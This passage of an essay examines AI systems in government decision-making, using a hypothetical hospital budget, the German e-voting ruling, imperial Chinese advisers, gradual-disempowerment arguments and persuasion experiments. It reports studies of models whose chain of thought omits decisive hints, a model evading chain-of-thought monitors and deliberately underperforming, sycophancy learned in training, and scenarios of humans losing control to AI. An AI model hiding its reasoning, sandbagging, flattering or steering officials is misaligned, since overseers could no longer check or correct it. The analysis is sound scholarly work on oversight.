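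Governments could meet these conditions for some tasks. If a system forecasts winter hospital admissions, auditors can compare the forecast with the number of patients who arrive. They can also test whether the system allocates similar sums to similar regions. Other outcomes cannot be observed. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he would commit a crime, nobody can see what he would have done if released. Nor can anyone see what would have happened under a hospital budget that the minister did not choose.

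Auditors also have to decide what counts as a good result, for example whether to measure lives saved or years of life saved. Auditing results is therefore a good reply to the objection that nobody can know whether an opaque system forecasts well, but it cannot replace public reasons for the system's goals.

### Fluent reasons that may not be the real ones

Language models can give reasons for anything, but this does not necessarily solve the problem of opacity. Many write out a "chain of thought", a text in which they work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers have found that this text can be misleading about how the model reached its answer.

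In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer from B to C, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such experiments, in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. In one of them, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the hint appeared in the reasoning only 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a detailed chain of thought can omit what decided the answer.

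The same thing could happen with the hospital budget. Suppose the system raises the coast's share because a document in its files shows that the prime minister's constituency is there. The written justification might cover only ageing and waiting lists. Every sentence in it could be true, but it would leave out the fact the opposition would most want to know.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, reports that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, though a model may also go on writing long after it has reached an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, but the experiment used only one kind of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that a chain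 of thought that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than false. That difference matters less to someone trying to hold a government to account, since an omission can mislead her as badly as a falsehood.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) analyses 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and finds that about 21.7 per cent nevertheless rely on it, in their methods or safety arguments, as a way of understanding a model. The paper recommends that researchers check the reasoning by other means before relying on it in this way, but continue to use it for communication and for spotting misbehaviour.

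Monitoring an AI model by reading its chain of thought may be getting harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing.

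OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to break safety and security rules, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often. A ministry that upgraded from Sol to Astra would therefore get a model that behaved better by OpenAI's own measurements, but its reasoning would be harder to check, so citizens would have to put more trust in those measurements.

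Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. OpenAI used a "looped" design, in which a model can run its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. A government that buys its models from such companies would have little control over this unless it made readable reasoning a condition of purchase.

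Researchers can test a model's stated reason without examining its internal workings. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers ask the model which factor was decisive, change that factor and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the system attributes the coast's extra money to its ageing population, an auditor can submit the same files with a younger population. If the coast still gets 200 million, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. This is probably the most practical check for a public body, but it tests one reason at a time, and a budget may depend on hundreds.

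Newer tools try to describe a model's internal workings in words. One of these, the natural language autoencoder, describes an internal state in a sentence and then tries to reconstruct the state from that sentence. Developers score it on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can score well without being faithful, just as a chain of thought can lead to the right answer without showing how the model found it. Research may still remove this kind of opacity, but a fluent description needs the same independent testing as a fluent chain of thought.

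### Votes that anyone can check

Germany's highest court has decided how much citizens must be able to check when the state uses computers in elections. In the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts used electronic voting machines, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2009). Two voters challenged this, and on 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional, though it let the election result stand.

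The machines stored votes only electronically. A voter saw on a display that the machine had registered her vote, but neither she nor the polling staff could check that it had recorded the vote correctly. The judges held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Official tests of sample machines and publication of the source code could not replace such checks, since only specialists could evaluate them. The judges accepted that a voting machine could satisfy the constitution if it also printed each vote on paper, for the voter to see and officials to recount.

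The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had helped to show how easily people could manipulate such machines. It welcomed the judgment as the end of a "culture of expertism" in which voters had to take someone else's word that the system worked.

Part of the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning would apply to government in general. The court derived its rule from the principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law, and said that under the rule of law citizens must be able to see what state bodies do. But it relied heavily on the special role of elections, which it called the first and most important part of the chain that connects the people with those who exercise state power. Elections are also easier to check than most of what government does, because a vote count, unlike a hospital budget, has one right answer that any patient person can verify.

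If the standard applied literally to all public decisions, it would forbid much of ordinary government. Few citizens can check a central bank's model of inflation or the evidence that a medicine is safe. People accept the resulting decisions partly because rival experts can examine them and elected politicians can change the rules. German judges would probably not require every budget calculation to be simple enough for any voter to repeat.

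A more modest version of this requirement could apply to government. The judges required citizens to be able to check the essential steps, though not every detail, and to have a record that did not depend on the machine. For the hospital budget, anyone could check what goals parliament had set, what data each region had sent, how much money it received and who had approved the sum. The equivalent of the paper ballot would be figures on waiting times and deaths that hospitals collected independently of the system. The calculation that turned the data into sums might remain too complex for most people, so this version would still leave experts to check that step.

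A government might reply that an opaque system saves more lives. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment suggests how to assess that claim. The court allows limited exceptions to public checking to serve other constitutional interests, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part. Defenders of the voting machines argued that the machines prevented counting errors. The judges answered that a machine with an independent record could prevent the same errors, so there was no need to give up the check. By the same reasoning, a ministry would have to show that its opaque system saves more lives than a system citizens could check, not just more than the old officials did.

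The case for the stricter standard is strongest where a system decides alone and voters choose every few years whether to renew its mandate. No minister would answer for individual decisions between votes, so voting would be the public's main means of control. Voters without special knowledge would therefore need to be able to check the evidence they rely on.

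## How could elected officials become figureheads?

A figurehead is an office-holder who keeps formal control but has lost substantive control. Max Weber thought that rulers of every kind ran this risk. In his essay on bureaucracy, published posthumously in 1922, he wrote that a political master normally faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an expert, whether the master is a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or a people with the right to hold referendums. When Frederick the Great issued decrees against serfdom in Prussia, for example, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

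Weber pointed out that indispensable people can lack power, as slaves did in societies that depended on their work. Likewise, a minister whose ministry could not function without an AI system would be a figurehead only if the system's output also determined her decisions.

Niu explains how elected officials could become figureheads without anyone seizing power. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. These correspond closely to formal and substantive control. Someone who handles a ruler's information can acquire *potestas* while the ruler keeps *auctoritas*. Niu calls this the Chancellor Trap and illustrates it with three episodes from imperial China.

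### Choosing what the minister reads

After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, the Tang emperors found their regular bureaucracy too slow for sending orders to military commanders, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually began to decide which reports the emperor read first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, a report of a famine could not affect his decision to approve a military campaign if it reached him afterward. According to an official history that Niu quotes, the eunuchs in charge of these messages eventually became more powerful than the chancellor.

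An AI system that answers questions from a ministry's files makes a similar selection. It typically turns the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then passes the few documents closest to the question to a language model. Suppose the health ministry holds 4,000 documents about hospitals and the system uses 20 of them for its draft budget. A letter from a nursing college on the coast, reporting that half its places are empty, might not mention budgets or admissions and could rank 300th. The minister would see a list of 20 sources that looks thorough, but she would never learn why coastal hospitals cannot staff their wards.

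A private secretary also decides what a minister reads. In one respect the software is easier to check than the secretary or the eunuch, because it can take a few seconds to list everything it passed over. But the list only helps if somebody asks for it and has time to read it.

### Signing the draft

In 1380 the Hongwu emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. This left him with more documents than one person could answer. His successors came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members wrote a proposed reply to each document on an attached slip of paper. Only the emperor could approve or rewrite the replies, which he did in red ink. In practice, according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

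Niu attributes this to the effort a rejection took, since the emperor would have had to go back to the documents and write a better reply himself. Approval is also easier for the hospital minister, who can sign the budget in a minute, whereas a proper check of all eight regions takes a statistician 80 working days. A faster system widens this verification gap. If the supplier offered a new division every month instead of every year, checking each one would take 960 working days a year, which is full-time work for more than four statisticians.

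A draft also narrows the options the minister considers. When she is given a finished budget with eight sensible figures, she has no reason to look for alternatives she may not have thought of, such as closing two small hospitals and spending the money on ambulances.

This account simplifies the Chinese history. Ming emperors often let eunuchs do the writing in red ink, so the secretaries had rivals for control of the reply. Emperors of the next dynasty, the Qing, regained lost control in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries by having certain officials send sealed reports directly to them, bypassing the people who sorted reports and drafted replies. Niu chose the three episodes to show different ways of losing control, so they are not evidence of how often rulers lose it.

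### Who takes the blame

Niu points out that an official who overrides a system and makes a mistake bears full responsibility for ignoring an advanced tool. If she follows the system and it is wrong, she can say that it was usually reliable or that nobody could have known. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her own figure for the coast is better than the system's. If she overrides the system and is right, voters won't notice. If she is wrong, a newspaper can print the system's figure next to hers. Approving the system's figure is safer for her career, even though overriding it would probably be better for patients.

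This does not hold for every kind of mistake. In 2023 lawyers in New York submitted a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge punished the lawyers. Niu cites the case as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a machine absorbs the blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. But if people are blamed for following a machine too, they have a good reason to check it. The lawyers' mistake was easy to prove because anyone could check whether the cases existed. A minister who follows a bad draft of a hospital budget is in much less danger, because there is no way to look up the correct budget.

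Niu's third episode is about officials being punished for telling the truth. In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some said it was a horse, some said it was a deer, and some kept quiet. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, everyone knew they could be punished for contradicting him, and the emperor could no longer expect honest reports.

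Niu compares this with the way developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, and the training rewards the ones they like, so the model may learn to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The comparison is loose, because the Qin officials flattered the chancellor at the emperor's expense, while a flattering model would flatter the minister herself. If it agreed with everything she said, she would be badly informed, but she would still be making the decisions. The story fits the minister's staff better. An official who keeps reporting errors in a system that the government has paid for and praised may get a reputation for being obstructive, and her colleagues will notice what reporting errors did to her reputation.

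### Fewer checkers and less time

Once officials rarely reject a draft, the people who could check it look like an unnecessary expense, and they may also become harder to find. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that employers and workers stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. A student who hears that AI will soon divide hospital budgets has little reason to spend five years learning health statistics, so a ministry might be unable to replace its statisticians.

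Legislatures can lose expertise even without AI. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had analysed scientific and technical questions for members since the 1970s. Several attempts to revive it have failed.

Competition then puts governments that decide slowly at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on human judgement to fall behind others in defence, diplomacy and economic planning. This is a serious worry for air defence, where a few seconds can matter, but foreign rivals gain little if a country takes months to divide its hospital budget.

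Pressure can also come from inside the government. Suppose the finance ministry uses its own system during budget talks and sends the health minister a new proposal every evening, with an answer due the next morning. Her statisticians cannot check the figures for even one region overnight. She can reply with unchecked figures from her own system, or she can ask for more time while other ministers settle the budget without her. The timetable prevents people from exercising judgement, although neither ministry intended that.

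### Do digital governments fail less, or only less visibly?

If AI systems and digital procedures absorb mistakes before anyone outside notices them, the public should hear of fewer failures. Niu looked for this pattern in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, contained an incident for each country in each year. To measure how much each government did online, Niu used the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Niu then compared each country with itself over time, matching each year's incident record with the previous year's index and allowing for a trend common to all the countries.

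| Outcome | Explanatory measure | Coefficient (standard error) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI incident on record | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 observations, 10 countries |
| Any AI incident on record, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 observations, 6 countries |
| Rate of incidents per million people | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 observations, 10 countries |
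| Concentration of AI talent | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 observations, 10 countries |

On the first estimate, a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident the following year. In the logit model, the odds of a recorded incident fall by almost half for the same rise. The index does not predict the rate of incidents, and Niu infers that digital government affects whether any failures become public, but not how many do.

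This evidence is weak. The first estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The logit estimate is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the model has to leave out the four countries where the outcome never changed. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so about half of the annual values cannot be new measurements. Niu describes the third model as covering only cases with a recorded incident, yet it uses as many observations as the first, which makes its result hard to interpret.

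The measures also match the theory poorly. The index covers online public services, not whether ministers rely on AI advice. The database includes failures by private companies, such as self-driving car accidents, which a good government website is unlikely to conceal. Niu presents the exercise only as a test of whether the theory is plausible.

Even a strong correlation could mean only that capable governments make fewer mistakes. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, because a bureaucracy that corrects its errors and one that hides them would both have a clean public record. Niu doubts this explanation because Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair both did harm for years in highly digitised states. Those cases prove that serious errors can persist in such states, but they cannot show how many others never became public. Auditors could settle the matter by checking a random sample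 of decisions in each country. Niu would be right if highly digitised governments made as many errors as the others but fewer of them became public.

### Governments that need their citizens less

A minister's power also depends on voters, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken voters too. In their view, governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, keep the economy and the civil service running, and serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their people.

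If machines did most of this work, the government would have less to fear from ignoring its citizens. Suppose taxes on wages fall from half of a government's revenue to a tenth, and a few AI companies pay most of the rest. A general strike would then do much less damage to the budget, and the government would have much more reason to fear one of those companies moving abroad. If the police relied on automated surveillance and the army on autonomous weapons, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order to suppress a protest.

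Kulveit and colleagues think that delegating government to AI could look like good government for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue. Politicians would "ostensibly" make the decisions, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the worst case, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their societies and might even die out. They doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, since companies that grew rich from automation could spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

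Their main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work and no military service, yet parties compete for their support because they vote in large numbers. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and taxpayers whom the government still needs, and that no country has yet had to do without all three groups at once.

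Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out conflict. Every feedback in the scenario makes the loss of human influence worse. Jedlička finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who believe that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing power to machines could therefore produce strikes, new parties and restrictive laws well before the machines were capable of taking over. Jedlička does not find this reassuring, because the conflict itself could be very disruptive.

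The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the pressure in each part of society would spread to the others and make resistance difficult. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the outcome is open, but offers historical analogies instead of evidence that resistance would succeed. In a democracy, much of that resistance would have to go through elected officials, who could ban a system or tax its owners but would need enough independent expertise to write a law that worked.

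### Could an AI adviser talk a minister round?

An adviser may also change an official's mind. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The revised version describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

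AI was more persuasive than every group of people it faced. It shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

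The advantage seems to come from how fast AI supplies information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

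The researchers had told the AI to persuade people by giving them information. A conversation of that kind looks much like a good briefing, so a minister could not easily tell from its style whether a system was informing her or persuading her. Knowing the subject protected participants only a little. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

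But the participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, and their answers had no consequences for policy. A minister has staff, colleagues who disagree with her and a position she has defended in public. She would also usually know that her adviser was an AI system. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody knows whether daily conversations with the same system would keep the effect going, which matters more for a minister than the effect of any single conversation.

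The experiments also tested systems that researchers had told to argue for one side, so they do not show that an ordinary AI adviser would try to steer a government. If one did, it might well be because its supplier had decided which positions it would argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give its makers this kind of influence. A minister can also become a figurehead without being persuaded of anything, by signing drafts she has no time to read.

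### Haven't ministers always depended on experts?

Weber's dilettante minister already faced expert human officials, so a sceptic could say that AI only changes who the experts are. Whether AI makes a minister's position worse depends on what has kept human experts in check.

Rivalry among advisers is one check on their power. Weber described how kings formed councils of experts and had them criticise one another's written opinions, so that no single adviser could control the decision. A health minister can do the same by asking a university economist to review her statisticians' work. AI could make such reviews much faster, since a second system can check a draft in minutes. These reviews would help less if every ministry bought its system from the same company.

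Rival advisers are useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three statisticians each misjudge whether a region needs more money one time in ten, and their errors are independent. The majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong one time in twenty is more accurate than any of the three, but three copies of it will tend to make the same errors, so their majority will still be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Human experts can share errors too, as when most economic forecasters failed to predict the financial crisis of 2008. But a single model advising every ministry could repeat one mistake across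 a whole government on the same day.

Human experts are also restrained by what they could lose, but less than it might seem. Weber observed that an error in official statistics has no direct consequences for the responsible official, whereas a businessman who miscalculates may lose his firm. A company that sells AI to governments can likewise lose contracts and customers, but that risk no longer restrains the company if the government cannot manage without it.

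The experts' stake in the society they serve is the hardest thing to replace. The statistician who divides the hospital budget will probably be a patient one day, and so will her parents. If the system closed too many maternity wards, she might object because she had given birth in one. An AI system will never need a maternity ward, though it can learn that people care about them. A personal stake can also distort advice. For example, a statistician who lives in the capital may be too generous to its hospitals.

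In other ways, AI could serve ministers better than officials do. Weber thought that bureaucracies kept their knowledge secret to protect their power, and that they benefited from a badly informed parliament. A program has no career to protect, and a government could require it to record everything it does. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems that remain under control also would not take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders they disagreed with. Frederick's officials could ignore his decrees against serfdom, but a well-built program might have carried them out. A minister who knew what she wanted could have more power over her ministry than any of her predecessors, though she would have less if she relied on the same program to choose her goals.

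The sceptic is right that figureheads are nothing new, since a minister with one trusted adviser and no time may already be one. But several human advisers compete with each other, make independent errors and have a personal stake in their advice. Replacing them with a single system would remove all three of these features, and only some of them can be restored.

### An analyst for every legislator

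The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are more hopeful in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). They argue that AI could help legislators and their small staffs with research and drafting, for which they now often depend on lobbyists or the executive. A legislature with that help could write more detailed laws and leave fewer decisions to government agencies. Schneier and Sanders do not think this will happen automatically, because AI adds to the power of whoever uses it, whether their aims are good or bad.

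Suppose a member of parliament for the capital has two assistants and wants to know why her region is losing 200 million euros. In the past, she could only have asked the minister and hoped for an honest answer. Now she can give the eight regional reports to a different company's model and ask what the ministry's draft leaves out. It might find the shortage of nurses in an appendix to the coastal report, and her assistants could confirm it by phoning the nursing college. She would then go to the committee with a question that the minister could not dismiss.

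This is the kind of independent knowledge that Weber said bureaucracies tried to keep from parliaments, and AI makes it available to members who could never have afforded it. The member only needs to find one important omission that others can verify, not redo the whole budget. Checking is much easier when the second system points to a particular document than when it produces another complete set of figures.

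The executive will have the same tools and usually better data. France's public finance directorate has already built a language model, LLaMandement, that summarises parliamentary amendments for civil servants. If legislators use AI to send a ministry ten times as many questions, the ministry may use AI to write the answers, and then neither side may read most of what it sends. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and a legislator may similarly be no better at judging her own analyst than the minister is at judging hers.

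The two forecasts therefore concern different gaps. AI could narrow the gap between what a minister knows and what a backbencher knows, while both fall further behind the systems that advise them. Whether the backbencher can catch up with the minister depends heavily on the records she can obtain. If the ministry and the supplier, which owns the cleaned-up data, both refuse to release them, her analyst can examine only what the ministry has published.

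## What would be left for people to do?

Many human roles would survive even if AI systems made most public decisions. For example, a legislator who cannot get the supplier's records could still vote on the hospital budget, question the minister and open a new ward. Some roles would give people real control over part of the government, while others would only appear to. The table compares seven roles using the six-part test of control: information, competence, time, a real alternative, the ability to refuse and the power to replace the system.

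| Role | What the person does | Parts of the test she can pass | When the role becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Says what the system should achieve | Competence and time; information, if she sees results | The goals are so vague that the system chooses between them |
| Vetoing | Refuses a proposal | Refusal, if doing nothing is tolerable | Refusing is worse than accepting a bad proposal |
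| Signing | Makes a decision official | None needed | People take the signature as proof of a check |
| Bearing responsibility | Answers for harm | Refusal and replacement | She could not have prevented the harm |
| Auditing | Checks decisions afterwards | Information, competence and time | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Ceremony | Represents the state | None needed | People believe that she governs |
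| Voting | Chooses and dismisses those in charge | Replacement | The winners cannot change what the system does |

### Setting goals

Sætra would let citizens choose society's values and leave the policies to a machine. Thomas Christiano had worked out a similar division between citizens and human officials in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens would choose the aims of society, and legislators, civil servants and experts would find the means. He later explained in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015) that he wanted to keep citizens "in the driver's seat" without asking them to neglect their jobs and families.

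Christiano divides the work between aims and means because a society can identify people who know more than others about means, but people disagree too deeply about values for anyone to show publicly that one person is better than another at choosing aims. According to *values only voting* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he accepts that voters know too little to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one, but he thinks they are competent to say what a government should try to achieve.

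The aims citizens choose must be definite enough to guide policy. When two aims conflict, citizens must decide how much of one to give up for the other. They can also limit how the government pursues an aim, for example by protecting certain rights. They may not choose aims that contradict the equality that democracy is based on.

Suppose an election is fought over hospitals, and the new parliament tells the budget system to "reduce waiting times fairly". On the coast, 1,000 people face a 50-week wait for a new hip, and in the capital, 4,000 people face a 20-week wait for a cataract operation. The system has 10 million euros left and can spend it in only one region.

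| Where the money goes | Wait for a hip | Wait for a cataract operation | Average wait | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 weeks | 30 weeks |
| The coast | 30 weeks | 20 weeks | 22 weeks | 10 weeks |
| The capital | 50 weeks | 12 weeks | 19.6 weeks | 38 weeks |

Spending the money in the capital reduces the average wait most. It is also fair in the sense that a week of anyone's time counts the same. Spending it on the coast is fair in a different sense, because it brings the two waits closer together. A system given only those four words has to decide whose wait counts for more.

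Christiano could reply that parliament's instruction is incomplete because it doesn't say how to trade one aim against the other. Suppose parliament adds that each week beyond the thirtieth counts for more than an earlier week. The money would save 20,000 of these late weeks on the coast (1,000 patients times 20 weeks) or 32,000 earlier weeks in the capital (4,000 patients times 8 weeks). The coast gets the money if a late week counts for more than 1.6 earlier ones.

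A voter may believe that long waits are worse without knowing which of these numbers expresses her belief. Yet whoever picks the number decides where the money goes. In Christiano's scheme, elected legislators make such choices, and voters can dismiss them if they choose badly. If an AI system took over the legislators' work, it or its supplier would make these choices without being elected.

Even a definite goal can lead to results that nobody wanted. In the early 2000s, the British government told English hospitals to treat, admit or discharge emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, because the four hours began when a patient entered the building. Parliament could forbid an AI system to do this, but only if somebody had foreseen it. A general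 rule against cheating would leave the system to judge what counts as cheating.

People also work out what they want by learning what they could have. *Democracy on Mars 3*, Tantum Collins's essay on how settlers on another planet might design a government, compares a voter with a patient who wants a treatment that is gentle, quick and nearly free of side effects. Her doctor may have to explain that these wishes conflict and help her decide which matters most. Collins adds that people's moral and factual beliefs are hard to separate. A voter might favour equal waits for surgery because she assumes that a cataract is only a nuisance, then change her mind when she meets a taxi driver who cannot work until he has his operation.

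Christiano has moved partly towards this view. In his original theory, a society was democratic as long as officials pursued the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need good reason to be confident that officials are doing so. Christiano (2019) called the earlier model incomplete and added that people may rethink their aims once they see what a society pursuing those aims is like. Voters therefore have to keep checking the results and adjusting the weights on their goals.

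Most citizens could never check the results, and Christiano does not expect them to. People drive safely without understanding their brakes because they rely on a mechanic. Christiano thinks four things can make similar reliance reasonable in politics: solidarity, overlapping knowledge, competition and sanctions. Voters can rely on experts who share their aims, such as the economists in their own party. A chain of people connects scientists to voters, and each person understands part of what the next one knows. Rival parties have a reason to expose bad advice, and the people who gave it may lose their jobs. Voters can then learn that something has gone wrong without knowing the science.

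A single AI system that divides the hospital budget would weaken all four, partly because it belongs to no party. The ministry may have lost the statisticians who understood part of the system's work, and rivals may not have its data. If the government cannot manage without the supplier, the supplier has little to fear from sanctions.

Setting goals could favour people who already know how the system works. Christiano, drawing on the economist Anthony Downs, observes that lawyers and business people learn about government at work, while a dishwasher does not. If the deciding issue in an election were whether a late week should count for 1.5 or 2, hospital managers and the supplier's staff would immediately see what was at stake, but a dishwasher waiting for a new hip might not realise that the question affected her.

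Voters and their representatives could set goals much better if they first saw several complete budgets, each with a list of who would wait longer. But they would then be choosing partly among means, which Christiano's division was supposed to spare them. Caputo would also require AI systems that make rules to take public comments into account and answer them with reasons. Parliament could learn from the comments what its instructions had left out, although a system can answer many comments without changing anything.

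### Vetoing and signing

Someone with a veto must wait for a proposal and can then only accept or reject it, which limits even a well-informed official. Suppose the minister knows that the coast needs 100 million euros more, and regards a euro too many as being as bad as a euro too few. If she vetoes the system's draft, the coast gets no increase. She will therefore accept any increase below 200 million, because it would be closer to the right figure than no increase.

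In 1978, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much power take-it-or-leave-it proposals of this kind give to the person who makes them. An AI system can produce the same result unintentionally. If an error in its forecast leads it to propose 199 million, the minister can't get anything better by vetoing the draft, but she could by amending it if she had that power.

A veto is most useful when doing nothing is safe. An official who can stop a program from demolishing a historic building loses little by waiting a month to find out more. She also needs to find only one good reason to refuse, which is much less work than designing an alternative.

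Officials can lose a veto in practice by never using it. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, and one who tried today would cause a constitutional crisis. A minister whose predecessors had approved all 20 of the system's earlier budgets might find it hard to reject the next one, even if she saw a serious mistake in it.

Signing a document is useful even when the signer has not judged its contents, because the signature shows which draft is official, when it took effect and which office issued it. A registrar signs birth certificates without having attended the births, and this misleads nobody. Citizens, however, reasonably take a minister's signature on a budget to mean that she considered the budget and agreed with it. If she did not, it would be more honest to have a clerk stamp the document.

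### Bearing responsibility

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on well-known accidents with automated systems to develop the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest to the machine takes the blame and this protects the system's reputation. EPIC, a professional network of ethnographers for which Elish has presented the idea, notes that this can happen by accident or by design.

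In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, rather than Uber. She had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had some control, since she might have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But people are bad at the job she was given, which was to sit for hours in a car that usually drove itself and react within seconds when it failed.

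An elected official could end up in the same position. If patients die after a system's budget decision closes a hospital ward, newspapers blame the minister, who resigns, but the same system still allocates the next budget.

Someone must still be accountable for any deaths that government decisions cause, and a program cannot be. Engin and colleagues distinguish accountability from answerability. A program can be answerable, in that engineers can log its results and inspect how it reached them. Accountability requires someone whom others can punish, dismiss or overrule, and Engin and colleagues argue that only people and human institutions can take that on.

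Democracies also hold ministers responsible for things they did not do themselves. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his department's mishandling of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. The risk of having to resign gives ministers a reason to find out what their officials are doing.

That reason is useful only to someone who can act on it. It is fair to hold a minister responsible for the hospital system if she chose the supplier, could have paid for more checks and could have ended the contract, even if she understood none of the regional figures. Fear of losing her job may then lead her to use those powers. If she inherited a 20-year contract that she cannot end, dismissing her would punish someone without making patients safer. The predecessor who signed it and the supplier should answer for the harm instead.

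### Auditing

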